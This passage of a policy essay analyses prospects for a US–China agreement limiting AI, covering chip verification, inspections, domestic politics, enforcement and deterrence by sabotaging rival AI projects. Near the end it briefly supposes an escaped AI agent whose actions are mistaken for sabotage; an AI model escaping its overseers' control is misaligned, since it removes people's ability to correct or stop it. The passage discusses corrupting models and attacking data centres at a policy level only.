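The two studies disagree about why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the Americans could already see Soviet rockets in the early 1960s but couldn't tell missiles from space launchers, which used the same boosters and pads. By the 1970s the missiles stood in silos and were easy to distinguish from launchers. If that is right, better surveillance of data centres might help less than a change in what they contain. If developers come to use different chips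 for training models and for running them, an inspector could learn a lot by counting each type.

China's record in nuclear diplomacy is discouraging. In 2020 it refused an American invitation to join arms talks with Russia, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. It opened separate talks with Washington in 2023 but suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it caught up. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time, but according to KJZZ they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

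China trails in computing power too, so it could object to a limit on AI for the same reason. That objection would be weaker if the limit were an equal ceiling, which would restrain American companies first and leave China room to grow. China might find inspections harder to accept. Britain resisted them between the world wars because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and other countries did not know it. The Chinese government may likewise not want foreigners to count its chips if it wants the world to believe it is catching up.

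### Helping a rival to avoid accidents

Rivals have sometimes helped each other with safety while competing in weapons. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War. In the early 1960s Washington shared the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war that neither side wanted, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. More sophisticated locks were harder to share, and in the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided against giving the technology to China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

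*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI research. It assesses whether joint work in each area would make all AI more capable, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area of research | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Exposing details of hardware, or letting the rival plant a hidden weakness in the method |
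| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side may bend the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The rival could also use it to build stronger models |
| Evaluations | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Exposing techniques that bring out a model's full ability |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. A verification method would be less likely to have hidden weaknesses if the two sides developed it in public and paid outsiders to find faults.

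Bessent hopes to exchange methods for testing models before release, but this is one of the two harder areas. A test can serve as a guide to dangerous abilities, and it may also reveal what worries the country that wrote it. Tests for false or biased answers would be safe to share but wouldn't address the dangers the governments are talking about. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be easier, and the new incident channel needs it anyway. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), likewise begins with research on verification and leaves commitments on limits until the third of its four stages.

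### Politics in Washington

Governments have to want an agreement before they can usefully argue about inspections, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" suggests some interest, but he has no binding federal standard to offer, and the accord that technology executives signed in September is voluntary. If the two leaders agreed that every frontier model should be tested before release, Xi could order Chinese companies to comply, but Trump would be making the promise for companies that his government does not require to run the tests.

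Trump could make an agreement with China without the Senate, but his successor could drop it in 2029. A treaty would solve this, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. China saw Trump leave the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. A country that accepts inspections under an agreement like that can't take back what the inspectors have learned if the other side leaves.

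The split between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over selling chips also affects the talks. According to NDTV, the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the November restrictions, so Bessent is negotiating AI safety with China while trying to stop it from buying or renting advanced chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that these divisions give Beijing a reason to stay close to Trump. He has two years left in office, and an understanding that depends on his goodwill may not last after he leaves.

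Allegations of spying have made it politically harder to argue for selling chips to China. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for such sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies believed a business executive he had been involved with was gathering information for Beijing. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the allegation "unsubstantiated" and a smear, according to Financial Express' *Beijing rejects Chinese spy allegations involving Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its trade secrets or national security. The Justice Department said on the day Huang resigned that it had not concluded whether the woman was a spy, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. KJZZ reports that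 Lutnick and Trump face a backlash over their ties to Huang. Officials who now propose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres can expect a stronger backlash.

Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and the new Congress takes office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats are signalling a hard push for strict controls on advanced chips. Some Democrats also want mandatory safety rules, as Josh Gottheimer's support for "pacing" showed. The new Congress could therefore try to pass safety rules that would give American negotiators the standard they lack, along with chip controls that would make Beijing less willing to talk. Trump can veto both, and he has a stronger record of opposing safety rules.

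Political upheaval doesn't always prevent agreements. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control, according to a New Books Network summary. Public anger could have a similar effect in the United States. KJZZ reports that voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres, and that Trump replaced his cyber director after a series of technology outages.

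### Politics in Beijing

Chinese leaders see the chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back, which gives them a reason to distrust both the agreement and the inspectors. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China, and that China should have no "excessive illusions" about it.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how such distrust can defeat inspections even when there is little to find. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. Many American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons,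 and the United States invaded in 2003.

Chinese data centres present a milder form of the problem. An inspector who reads the serial numbers of smuggled chips can help Washington find out which dealer supplied them and close the route. Even if the United States promised not to punish past smuggling, its officials would still know what the inspection had revealed. China could therefore refuse inspectors without having broken any AI agreement, and Washington might well take the refusal as a sign of a violation. A neutral inspectorate would help only if both governments believed that neither could infiltrate it.

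Military secrecy is a further obstacle. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more than an open one, because inspectors learn more that they didn't already know. American data centres appear in planning applications, company accounts and local newspapers, so Beijing can learn a lot about them without inspections. Washington knows much less about Chinese sites and would have to ask for more inspections than it offered. For the same reason, the United States pressed for inspections during the Cold War and the Soviet Union resisted them.

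The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a partial solution. It provided for thorough monitoring of civilian reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could similarly provide for monitoring of commercial data centres but not military bases. It would be worthwhile only if satellites and intelligence agencies could detect a large computing cluster on a military base and the agreement treated such a cluster as a breach.

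### Who would punish a breach

No court could enforce an AI agreement between the United States and China, and each country can veto action by the UN Security Council. Koopmanschap and Barten review detection methods at length but leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation. The other country would have to respond itself, by resuming its own development or withdrawing something the violator values.

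Monitoring can deter cheating on an agreement only for a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up in less than six months. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

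With Gan's numbers, that happens after about 19 months. If both sides also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts about 25 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it lasts about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth starting. These numbers are illustrative and may be too optimistic, because they include the cost of monitoring but not the secrets it reveals. Even 32 months is well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test. Limiting new chips during the pause would make the agreement last longer.

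In the earlier example, too, the penalty for getting caught falls when a late response does little harm to the cheater. If it falls from 4 points to 2, inspectors need a 75% chance of catching a breach instead of 60%, which is the most that even the mild case allows.

Governments may also be slow to respond to violations because they want to protect the negotiating process, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues of Washington. The INF Treaty supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. Those five years are about ten times the response time in Gan's model after two years of pause. An analysis in War on the Rocks counters that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that countries have reached arms control agreements in tense periods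 as well as calm ones. By 2014 the INF Treaty had removed thousands of missiles from Europe and kept them out for more than two decades. But responding slowly to a few illegal missiles does less harm than responding slowly to a rival whose AI is speeding up its own research.

Trade could provide a faster penalty. Washington could relax some of its chip controls in return for compliance and restore them after a breach, since it can't threaten China with controls that are already in place. China would then risk losing continuing chip deliveries, although it would keep the chips it had already received. Beijing could use its rare earth exports similarly. The administration has shown little interest in such a bargain and tightened the chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

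### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is another possible punishment, and it doesn't require an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, or one it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every country expects this, none starts such a project. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They say they are describing existing incentives, not advocating attacks.

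*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres. It cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. These are weak precedents for a stand-off between nuclear powers, because Germany was already at war with the Allies, and neither Iran nor North Korea could do comparable damage to an American programme in return.

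Stable deterrence would require each country to see what the other is building and to be able to stop it. Progress towards a dangerous model is much harder to observe than a missile launch, and the two governments have not agreed on what would justify an attack. Stopping a project may also become difficult. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that developers may learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and covert sabotage. That would leave only missiles, and a threat to bomb data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia is either not believable or extremely dangerous. A country could also mistake the actions of an escaped AI agent for sabotage.

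Threats of sabotage also make inspections harder to accept. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the inspected country's main fear is that inspectors will gather information for an attack. If the punishment for a breach is an attack on data centres, the attacker could use a register of every chip and its location to choose targets.
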